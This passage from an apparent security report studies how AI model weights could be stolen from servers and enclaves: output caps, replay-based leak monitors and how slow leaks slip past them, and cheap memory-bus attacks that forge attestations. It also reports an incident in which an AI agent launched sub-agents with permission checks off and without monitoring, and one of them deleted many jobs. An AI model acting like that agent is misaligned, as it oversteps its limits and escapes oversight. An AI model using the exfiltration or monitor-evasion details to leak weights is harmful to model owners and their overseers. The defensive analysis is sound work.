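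The drafters say the cap assumes that the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that need to leave. If they aren't, the owner needs other controls. Text outputs are usually small enough. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages of 500 words a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A million such users receive 30 gigabytes a day. At that rate, 2 terabytes of weights would take 67 days to leave, even if they replaced every answer.

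But half an hour of video a day at a modest one megabit per second comes to 225 megabytes per user, or 225 terabytes for a million users. At that rate, the same weights would fit into less than 13 minutes of normal traffic. Access to a model's internal activations causes a similar problem. In the previous section's example, they take up 1.3 megabytes per token, so a million tokens produce 1.3 terabytes. The standard addresses this by keeping data-heavy work inside the protected network and letting only the results out.

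Anthropic has used limits of this kind since at least May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for its most capable models. It called its outbound limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new security measures. It expected the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, even if an attacker had broken into much of the company's network. It did not publish a figure for the limit. Setting the limits had already been useful, because the company first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

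The ASL-3 safeguards as a whole are meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Anthropic explicitly excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders, so the 2025 limits are not evidence that a cap can stop the attackers the SL5 Standard covers.

A cap also has to cover every route by which data can leave. If a server can write files to cloud storage that the attacker can reach, a limit on customer traffic doesn't help. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists technical controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The equipment that enforces the cap must also be out of the attacker's reach, which is hard to arrange if the attacker runs the building.

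### Replaying requests on a trusted machine

A cap limits how much data leaves, but the owner can also check whether the server is sending the right data. Rinberg and colleagues start from the fact that the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to choose among likely tokens almost completely determine a model's answer. If the owner fixes the random numbers in advance, a trusted machine can repeat a request and compare its tokens with those the server sent. If the server altered the answer to carry hidden data, its tokens will differ from those the model would have produced.

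The comparison can't require an exact match. Computers round numbers, and GPUs may add them in a different order each time, so two untampered runs sometimes produce different tokens. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token is under this normal variation and calculate how much information an attacker could hide in the variation.

In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, the paper's method left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. This makes a theft more than 200 times slower, which is how the earlier example arrived at 200 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the text. For a service with ten million answers a day, that could mean either 100,000 or 1,000 false alarms a day, if the rate applies to whole answers.

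Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted machine already has the complete answer and can process all its tokens together. This is typically three to ten times as fast as generating them one by one. The check can also run on separate, simpler equipment, since customers don't have to wait for it. But the trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, so the owner has another machine to protect. The method also can't help if the model is designed to leak its weights, because the trusted machine would produce the same answer.

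A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), shows how hard it is to turn such a check into a reliable alarm. In tests of four open models, 41 to 87% of honest responses differed from the replay in at least one token. Raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous produced at least one false alarm in nearly every simulated run of 250 honest responses. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time, so this was only one way of applying their method, but an operator would need some rule for doing so.

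Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose combining evidence over many responses. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each response. The factor is above 1 if the response differs from the replay in a way that is unusual for honest traffic, and at most 1 otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. For honest traffic, the expected score never rises above 1, so by a theorem from probability, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring what honest traffic looks like, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the traffic resembles the calibration sample, and new serving software or a different mix of prompts may require a new sample.

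The method caught every simulated leak by an attacker with limited knowledge of the server's random numbers, usually within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. Results were much less consistent for a better-informed attacker who leaked slowly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor detected none of these slow leaks within the test's 250 responses. They carried at most 0.03 bits per token, so leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, would need nearly three years to produce that many. The test doesn't show whether such a leak would go undetected for that long, since the monitor in a real service would check far more than 250 responses.

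Anthropic, which employs a co-author of both papers, has begun to try this approach. According to an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company has built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It also now signs all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, so it can detect changes to them. The signatures have caught one rare and harmless error. The update doesn't include an estimate of how much hidden data could still get past the prototype.

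### Compression shortens the time

All these calculations depend on the size of the stolen file, and a thief can make it smaller. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately and at full speed. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, by compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight and then training the result on a billion tokens. After this training, the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test was only 1.6% below the original's. The added training used about 0.01% as much data as the original training, so it would cost far less than building a model from scratch. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, which shows that the ability came from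 the compressed copy. The paper calls the compression 16-fold, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

The paper's higher figures are less certain. Its abstract gives a range of 16 to 100 times, and the paper suggests that a 70-billion-weight Llama model might shrink 160-fold. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, but it doesn't show how well the repaired model would work.

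The table applies the formula to a 1-terabyte model with 16-bit weights. In every row, 0.5% of the outgoing traffic can carry hidden data.

| Compression | At 1 TB of traffic a day | At 100 GB of traffic a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 days | 2,000 days |
| 4-fold, as in common use | 50 days | 500 days |
| 16-fold, close to the measured result | 12.5 days | 125 days |
| 100-fold, extrapolated | 2 days | 20 days |

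An owner who based the estimate on the full size of the weights would expect a theft to take most of a year, but a determined attacker might need less than two weeks. Assuming four bits per weight, as RAND advises, may therefore be too optimistic when choosing a cap. The table also shows the benefit of combining defences. Replay checking makes the theft 200 times slower, a tenfold lower cap makes it ten times slower again, and even 100-fold compression cancels only part of that slowdown.

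Brown and colleagues also examined ways to protect the weights themselves, including making them harder to compress. They thought the most practical was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that shows where a stolen copy came from. It is cheap and fairly robust, but it helps only after the theft.

None of these limits protects small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that a leak too slow to extract the weights may still be fast enough for other data. In an enclave service, the most valuable small secret is the 32-byte data key, because an attacker who has a copy of the encrypted weights needs only that key to decrypt them. No practical cap would noticeably delay a leak of 32 bytes. The owner can reduce this risk by having the loader erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and by keeping the encrypted copies behind the same outbound limit as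 the decrypted ones.

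## Physical and side-channel attacks on enclaves

Conditions 1 and 2, on isolation and attestation, depend on chips that a model's owner can't open and inspect. The best evidence about the chips' security comes from researchers who try to break them, and they have succeeded many times since the autumn of 2025. Some of their attacks need brief access to a server's motherboard, while others need only the control of the host that the attacker already has under the threat model.

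### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. The ciphertext of each block depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The key doesn't change while the enclave is running, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times. The table uses made-up two-digit ciphertexts to show what someone watching the connection between processor and memory would see.

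| Write | Address | Data (hidden) | Ciphertext (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | yes | 83 |
| 2 | 500 | no | 17 |
| 3 | 500 | yes | 83 |
| 4 | 620 | yes | 46 |

An observer who can't decrypt the memory can still see when a later write to an address produces the same ciphertext as an earlier one. If they know the earlier value was "yes", they know the later one is too. With enough known values, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts for that address. Intel (2026) says in a technical paper on its memory protections that the encryption keeps data secret from a physical attacker who sees the ciphertext once, but not from one who watches it change.

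Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness, because they varied the encryption on every write. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues link the change to Intel's move to servers, where it wanted to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The server chips also lack the older chips' protection against replay, in which an attacker feeds the processor old data.

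### Keys from fully updated servers

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues used this weakness against servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket and recorded the ciphertexts passing through. Their setup cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000, and used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy. The attacker also needs control of the operating system.

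On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies separately for each machine. The machine uses it to certify the keys that sign attestations. A small enclave written by Intel holds this key in ordinary encrypted memory. To sign, the enclave works through the secret key a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed value for each group of bits. The researchers had learned which ciphertext matched which value, so each lookup revealed a few bits, and they could recover the whole key from a single signature. Intel's own checks rated the machines as fully up to date.

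The AMD result is narrower because the researchers extracted keys belonging to a customer's software, not the key with which the AMD chip signs attestations. They used a server with a Zen 5 processor and ciphertext hiding, a recent feature that stops the hypervisor from reading an enclave's ciphertext. The stolen keys were signing keys used by OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code is constant-time, so its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the key. This didn't prevent the attack, because the interposer captures ciphertexts of the values themselves. *TEE Anchor* names SGX and TDX as the designs that keep the attestation key in main memory, where such an attack can reach it.

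This kind of eavesdropping is poorly suited to copying weights directly. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, and an observer could recognise them only if they had already seen the same eight weights at the same address and known what they were. But a thief doesn't need to copy weights this way if they can use a stolen signing key to get the 32-byte key that decrypts the whole file.

### What one stolen key opens

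Suppose an attacker already has a copy of the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. They buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract its certification key in their own workshop, and forge an attestation containing the approved loader's measurement and their own public key. The owner's key service can't distinguish this attestation from a genuine one, so it sends them the data key. The attacker never touches the owner's servers, whose enclaves keep working normally.

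If the key service accepts any genuine chip, a thief who steals the key from one chip elsewhere can obtain the weights, however well the owner guards its own machines. The vendor can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but a careful thief would use the key only once, so revocation may come too late.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with NVIDIA's GPUs without breaking into one. They forged a TDX attestation and presented it with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Two applications built with Phala's dstack, a toolkit for running programs in TDX, then passed NVIDIA's checks while running without any enclave protection. One was a front end for a language model. An owner normally relies on the CPU's attestation to know that the virtual machine has checked its GPU, so if an attacker can forge that attestation, the owner can't tell whether the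 check was made.

The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all keep the same master key in an SGX enclave. They took one machine's private key from its enclave's memory and used it to obtain the network's master key, without forging an attestation. A model service that gives every server the same data key has a similar weakness, since an attacker needs to compromise only one server to get the key.

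Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on the day of the disclosure, lists the 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. It repeats that Intel considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no microcode update can change how existing chips encrypt memory.

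### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that some of the same researchers had published weeks earlier. WireTap also passively monitors the memory bus, but on older servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack costs less than $1,000 and extracts the key used for SGX attestation.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, appeared at about the same time. It uses an active interposer to make two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. KU Leuven says in its announcement that the attack costs under 50 euros and leaves no trace. The university mentions data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard.

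Intel did not plan to list either attack in the public register of vulnerabilities, but suggested that an integrity mode on some newer Xeons could partly defend against Battering RAM. The mode stores a short keyed checksum with each 64 bytes of memory, so the processor can detect altered or moved data. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to a team that included Battering RAM's first author, states that AMD plans no mitigation for this kind of attack.

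In September 2026, much of the same team presented an active attack on DDR5 in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). They built a device that drops selected writes to memory. The processor later reads the old contents, which decrypt correctly, so it cannot detect that the newer data never arrived. On TDX, the researchers used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations. The device runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, a page of news summaries, reports that it costs under $200. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, and Intel and AMD again called the attack out of scope.

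| Attack | Cost of the device | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | The attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | On Intel, read and write access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel's certification key; customers' keys on AMD |
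| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, control of the virtual machine and forged attestations |

The active attacks threaten weights more directly than the passive ones. While a model loads, the confidential virtual machine holds the decrypted weights, and afterwards it still holds the GPU session keys. An attacker who can read that machine's memory at the right moment doesn't need to deceive the key service.

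### Attacks that need no physical access

The vendors accept responsibility for attacks that come through software, and usually fix them. CacheWarp, from 2023, was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered memory, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. A processor keeps recent writes in its cache before sending them to memory. A malicious hypervisor could make the processor discard some of these writes, so the protected virtual machine carried on with old values. For example, if a lost write recorded that a login had failed, a program might continue as if the login had succeeded. Attackers could use this to break into the virtual machine and gain administrator rights.

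In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors verify updates to microcode, the low-level code that tells a processor how to carry out its instructions. The processors are supposed to accept only updates signed by AMD, but the signature check relied on an insecure hash, so an attacker with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode. AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 because malicious microcode could expose or alter the contents of a protected virtual machine. The attestation report shows whether a machine has AMD's fix, so a model owner can refuse machines without it.

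Several more attacks on AMD processors followed in 2026.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | Control of the host, with hyperthreading on | Secret keys and full control inside the virtual machine, on Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode updates in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | Control of the host during start-up | Access to protected memory and forged attestations | Firmware updates |
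| BadFuse (May) | Control of the host and its firmware | The root secret behind attestation on EPYC Milan | No action |
| Mior (November) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Access to protected memory and forged attestations | Security firmware dated August; wider update planned for December |
| Skyfall (November) | Control of the hypervisor | Data from protected memory | Microcode dated August; wider update planned for November |

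Researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany, who had also found CacheWarp, discovered StackWarp. The attack shifts the stack pointer, which marks where a program's current data are. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that one faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key. AMD nevertheless rated the flaw medium severity. For sensitive virtual machines, one of the researchers advised operators to consider temporarily turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

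Fabricked and Mior both misdirect traffic on the links inside the processor while the server starts. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked worked every time in the researchers' tests. XCA's *Mior* (2026), a page by the attack's discoverers, explains that AMD's security processor appears to complete its checks while important memory protections remain unset. This seriously undermines both conditions, because the attacker can read the weights in memory or forge the evidence for another machine. AMD planned to give server makers the wider update for Mior only in December 2026, a month after the details became public.

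The list doesn't show that Intel's processors are safer against software attacks. Unmitigated Risk mentions two software attacks on TDX from 2024, TDXdown and Heckler. TDXdown allowed the host to run a protected machine one step at a time and count its instructions.

### A secret that makes updates useless

An owner can usually recover from a software flaw by refusing to release keys to machines without the fix. AMD supports this by giving each firmware version a different signing key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the chip derives these keys from one root secret. In simplified form, the secret for version v is

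secret(v) = the root secret, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware at version 3 receives the root secret hashed 252 times. It can hash again to get the secret for version 2, but can't undo a hash to get the one for version 4. An attacker who controls a machine with old firmware therefore can't sign as if it had new firmware. But anyone with the root secret can compute the secret for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

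Shen and Qin obtained that root secret on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, and then found that the chip didn't properly protect the stored secret against changes. AMD can't remove the older flaw from existing chips because the boot code containing it is permanent. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on that flaw.

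AMD responded to the older flaw by giving the fixed firmware a higher version number, but an attacker who has the root secret can defeat that measure. A key service that protects valuable weights should therefore reject all Milan chips, whatever firmware they report.

### Reading a model through patterns

Most of these attacks target keys or control of the machine, but HyperTheft (2024) extracted model weights through a ciphertext side channel, according to Unmitigated Risk. In this kind of attack, the attacker watches which ciphertexts change or repeat while a program runs. A model's intermediate results depend on its weights, so these patterns reveal some information about the weights. On earlier SEV-SNP processors, a hypervisor could collect the patterns without extra hardware because it could read an enclave's ciphertext. AMD's ciphertext hiding now prevents this, but TEE.fail showed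 that an attacker can still read the ciphertext with an interposer.

The danger is greatest for a model that runs on the CPU. When a GPU runs the model, the intermediate results stay mostly in the GPU's own memory, where neither the hypervisor nor a device in the CPU's memory socket can observe them. The weights still pass through the CPU's memory while the model loads, but this gives an observer far less to compare than thousands of answers would.

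Other side channels reveal more about users than about the model. TDXRay, published in 2026, reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a TDX virtual machine by tracking which parts of memory were used by the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer looks up pieces of text, so the addresses it visits depend on what the user wrote. Ordinary matrix multiplication visits the same addresses whatever the weights are, so the same method should reveal much less about them. In its own document titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes such techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and recommends that software developers write constant-time code.

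### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD point out that they never promised full protection against an attacker with physical access to the motherboard. Intel says it stated these limits in a 2021 publication on SGX for servers. Its 2026 technical paper lists only partial protection of confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against replay, even in integrity mode. In this view, the enclave protects against malicious software, and the building's operator is responsible for keeping intruders away from the hardware.

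In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address. A customer who trusted the operator would have less reason to pay for an enclave. Chuang and colleagues note that many blockchain services use enclaves specifically to avoid trusting operators, and they let anyone join with a machine at home. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* attributes part of the confusion to exaggerated promises by companies that use enclaves.

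Both sides describe the products accurately, but the vendors' security boundary is a poor fit for a model owner who sees the operator as a threat. An operator who already controls the host needs only a cheap device and a few minutes to meet the remaining requirement for an attack. RAND's SL4 also requires enclaves that withstand physical attack, which current server CPUs don't provide.

Vendors partly choose which physical attacks they take responsibility for. In December 2025, AMD released a firmware update against a physical attack on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the update as an extra layer of defence, even though the attack falls outside the threat model. The attacks on memory encryption have no firmware fix, so refusing responsibility for them also lets vendors avoid a redesign.

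### Stronger memory encryption

A lasting fix would have to vary the encryption on every write, so that an observer can't build a dictionary, and add a freshness check, so that the processor can reject old data. Both require the processor to count its writes to each part of memory. A terabyte contains nearly 16 billion 64-byte lines. That many counters won't fit inside the chip, so most would have to be stored in the same exposed memory and would need protection themselves. *TEE Anchor* gives performance as one reason Intel discontinued the older SGX design, and describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

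Intel's integrity mode is available now, but it doesn't close the gap that DDRop uses, because an old line of memory comes with its old checksum and the two still match. Intel also suggests that software mix a changing value into each block that holds a secret. This takes extra memory, which would be a serious problem for terabytes of data but hardly matters for a 32-byte key. The owner also can't apply it to the certification key that TEE.fail stole, because only Intel can change the enclave that holds it.

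### Registers of machines with known locations

The owner of the weights can refuse to release the decryption key to a chip unless someone trustworthy vouches for the chip's location. Each processor already reports a unique identifier, and the vendor's certificates tie its signing key to that identifier. If a thief stole the signing key from a second-hand server, the identifier tied to it would not be on the owner's list of vouched-for chips, even if the thief forged everything else in the attestation.

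*TEE Anchor* compares five versions of this idea, of which it is one.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Covers only SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a security component outside the enclave | That component can have flaws of its own |
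| Proof of Cloud | An alliance that votes on each machine | Costly checks, such as witnesses on site |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation willing to sign its chips' identifiers | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

The third scheme, which its designers explain in Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, combines a root of trust from the chip maker with one from the data centre. An owner with a fixed set of servers may not need any of these systems. It can list the identifiers of its own chips in the key service's policy, which Chuang and colleagues describe as the more restrictive option. This is the most useful remedy available today, because the owner then has to trust only the chips on its list rather than every genuine chip in the world.

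The list doesn't protect the machines on it from physical attack. Someone who reaches one with an interposer and steals its key can forge attestations from anywhere until the owner removes that chip from the list. *TEE Anchor* assumes that neither this attack nor tampering before delivery occurs. Its design lets an organisation withdraw a certificate immediately, without waiting for the chip maker, but the organisation has to notice the theft first.

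### Tying the GPU to the CPU

The use of a borrowed GPU attestation in TEE.fail suggests binding the CPU and GPU attestation reports more tightly. Current systems have the virtual machine check its GPU, which isn't enough when the virtual machine's report may be forged and the machine may not exist. The owner of the weights could keep a list of which GPU belongs with which CPU. An attacker would then need a fresh report from one particular GPU and couldn't rent a similar one elsewhere.

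A stronger design would encrypt the weights to a key that only the GPU holds, as the Ascend-CC prototype does with its accelerator. An attacker who forged a CPU attestation would then get only ciphertext. NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't work this way. Binding the CPU and GPU attestation reports more tightly would not stop an attacker from reading the weights while a genuine, correctly paired machine loads them.

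### Sealed boxes and guarded buildings

Hardware that resists physical attack has existed for decades. Unmitigated Risk describes the IBM 4758, a security module from the late 1990s that could run a customer's own code inside a sealed enclosure. The module erased its keys if someone opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. An AI server would be much harder to seal, since it gives off far more heat and technicians regularly replace its parts. RAND's sealed devices for SL5 would need similar protection at the scale of an AI server.

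A smaller step is to put memory in the same package as the processor, as the H100 already does, which leaves no socket for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package, which is slower, riskier and more likely to destroy the chip. Server CPUs would have to give up some of their replaceable memory for the same protection.

For now, the main defence is to keep attackers away from the machines, which is also what the vendors expect. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that users have to trust the physical location of a confidential virtual machine. Guards, locked racks and inspections after maintenance make it much harder for an outsider to install an interposer, but they offer little protection against the organisation that controls these measures.

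## Running the service in an owner's data centre, a rented cloud or a customer's building

An owner can run an enclave service in its own data centre, in a rented cloud or in a customer's building, using the same chips and software in each. Current server processors don't withstand physical attack, so security depends largely on who can open the rack. Guards and locked racks protect the server from outsiders, but not from whoever employs the guards.

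| | Owner's data centre | Rented cloud | Customer's building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can touch the hardware | The owner's technicians and contractors, and anyone who breaks in | The provider's technicians and contractors | The customer, for as long as it likes |
| What the enclave adds | The owner's administrators can't read the weights from memory | The provider's administrators can't either, if the design doesn't rely on their hypervisor | Stealing the weights takes an attack on the machine, not just a file copy |
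| What remains a matter of trust | The people who approve the loader, set the key policy or work on the racks | The provider's physical security, and sometimes its hypervisor | The customer's decision not to attack the machine |

The setting mainly affects the first three conditions: isolation, attestation and control of the key. The loader's code can be the same everywhere, and an answer reveals the same amount wherever the model runs.

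### The owner's own data centre

An owner that runs the service in its own data centre must guard against employees, contractors and intruders who have taken over an employee's account. Many of these people can log in to the servers but never go near them. If the enclave works, a login is not enough to copy the weights. An insider has to get a malicious loader approved, change the key service's policy or attach a device to a motherboard. Far fewer people can do any of these things, but they all answer to the same company, which has to make sure none of them can do so alone.

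In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls that protect the weights of its most capable models, and none of them is an enclave. Besides limits on outgoing data and on where anyone can store weights, the list includes these:

- A second employee has to approve access to the weights.
- Employees' computers run only software that the company has approved in advance.
- Only devices that the company manages can log in to systems that hold weights.
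- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the login is valid.

These controls make it hard for an outsider to use a stolen password. Anthropic doesn't claim they would stop what it calls sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Enclaves could help most against these insiders, since an engineer could then maintain such a system without being able to read the weights.

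According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second risk report, from August, kept this scope. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. It also expected theft to become harder to prevent, because new computing sites have security of varying maturity, AI models are improving faster than defences, and each barrier to misusing or distilling the hosted model makes stealing the weights more attractive. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

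A program can also be an insider. In an incident described on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, so staff learned of them only from the deletion. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Nothing in the account suggests that weights were at risk, but an enclave would shut out such an agent like any other software on the host.

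Anthropic is building its own data centres and making more use of bare machines, which it manages without a provider's hypervisor. In October 2026, it therefore added physical and platform security to a list of improvements, most of which it aims to complete by July 2027.

### A rented cloud

In a rented cloud, the provider's staff run the host, so the attacker could be one of the provider's ordinary administrators. Intel and AMD designed their confidential virtual machines for this situation. An owner can shut out the provider's administrators by using these machines with suitable accelerators and keeping the key service outside the provider's control, but the provider's technicians can still reach the motherboard.

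With the loader that Anthropic described in June 2025, the company still relied on its providers for physical security and the hypervisor. The design takes its attestation from a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that records what a machine loads as it starts. Cloud providers often supply a virtual machine's TPM in software, in which case the owner also depends on the provider for part of the attestation. Renting a bare machine removes the provider's hypervisor, but the machine is still in the provider's building.

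Anthropic's February report lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds among the places where customers can use its main models. A separate version for national security runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance and works from an accredited network. Anthropic's weights are therefore in buildings with quite different levels of protection.

Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, told a conference in June 2026 that AI developers need enclaves to deploy advanced models safely across such varied data centres, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026).

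### Are a cloud provider's executives insiders?

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised strong protection of its more dangerous models against several groups, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued on the forum LessWrong that the company was probably breaking this promise:

1. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
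2. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access, for example by having someone alter the access logs.
3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.
4. Anthropic therefore doesn't protect the weights against every corporate espionage team in the policy's scope.

Clinton replied that Anthropic applied the same safeguards in all its cloud deployments and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a policy change of 14 May 2025 addressed the concern. Anthropic (2026) records that this change put all sophisticated insiders out of scope. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

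Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that the providers had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI capability. He worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and thought an executive's theft would add little to that risk.

The dispute is about who counts as an insider. Karnofsky cited a US government definition that he read as including people at other companies who have authorised access. Habryka thought most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. On that narrower reading, the exclusion would cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 if it included the providers' staff. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the providers had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that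 the policy refers to systems that process weights, and that data-centre executives can walk up to those systems. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

Habryka did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year. The two sides disagreed more about what the policy promised than about what the safeguards could do. Anthropic did not publicly claim that the safeguards would stop a provider's senior executive, and they might not, since Anthropic relies on providers for physical security. The TEE.fail attack makes the third step of Habryka's argument plausible even for machines with enclaves.

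Anthropic's February 2026 report keeps the exclusion. It defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights and doesn't mention who employs them. This fits Karnofsky's reading, but a customer or regulator would still have to infer that a provider's executives are out of scope.

### What today's services prove, and to whom

Several companies already run AI models in enclaves or similar environments, mainly to prove to users that nobody else can read their data. The same hardware can meet some of a model owner's needs, but the companies' published promises are about prompts and answers, not weights.

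Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells an encrypted version of its Model Vault, a service that runs on machines dedicated to one customer. Each vault combines a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the customer's software checks an attestation, verified by Intel's attestation service, before sending anything. It then encrypts each request with a key created inside the enclave. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere, the cloud provider and the systems that manage the servers among the parties that can't read prompts or answers. The company says its own code in the enclave is open source and that anyone can reproduce the build.

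Cohere makes no such promise about the weights. The same enclave could protect them from the cloud provider, but Cohere would also have to keep them encrypted until the machine passed a separate check.

Cohere lists the risks that remain, including side channels, traffic patterns and attacks that need "deep physical access", such as power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and probing the chip. These physical attacks sound harder than those researchers have demonstrated since 2025, which need only a cheap device in a memory socket. The primer's statement that memory dumps yield "nothing useful" because they contain only ciphertext needs qualifying, since TEE.fail recovered keys by comparing ciphertexts.

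Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the service is meant to keep personal data from everyone except the user. Outside researchers can examine the server software on a Mac with the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

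In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute from its own data centres to Google Cloud, where another company controls the building. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* calls this the first time it has brought the service's privacy commitments to someone else's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists the hardware as Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to NVIDIA, Apple and Google built the models together, using technology behind Gemini.

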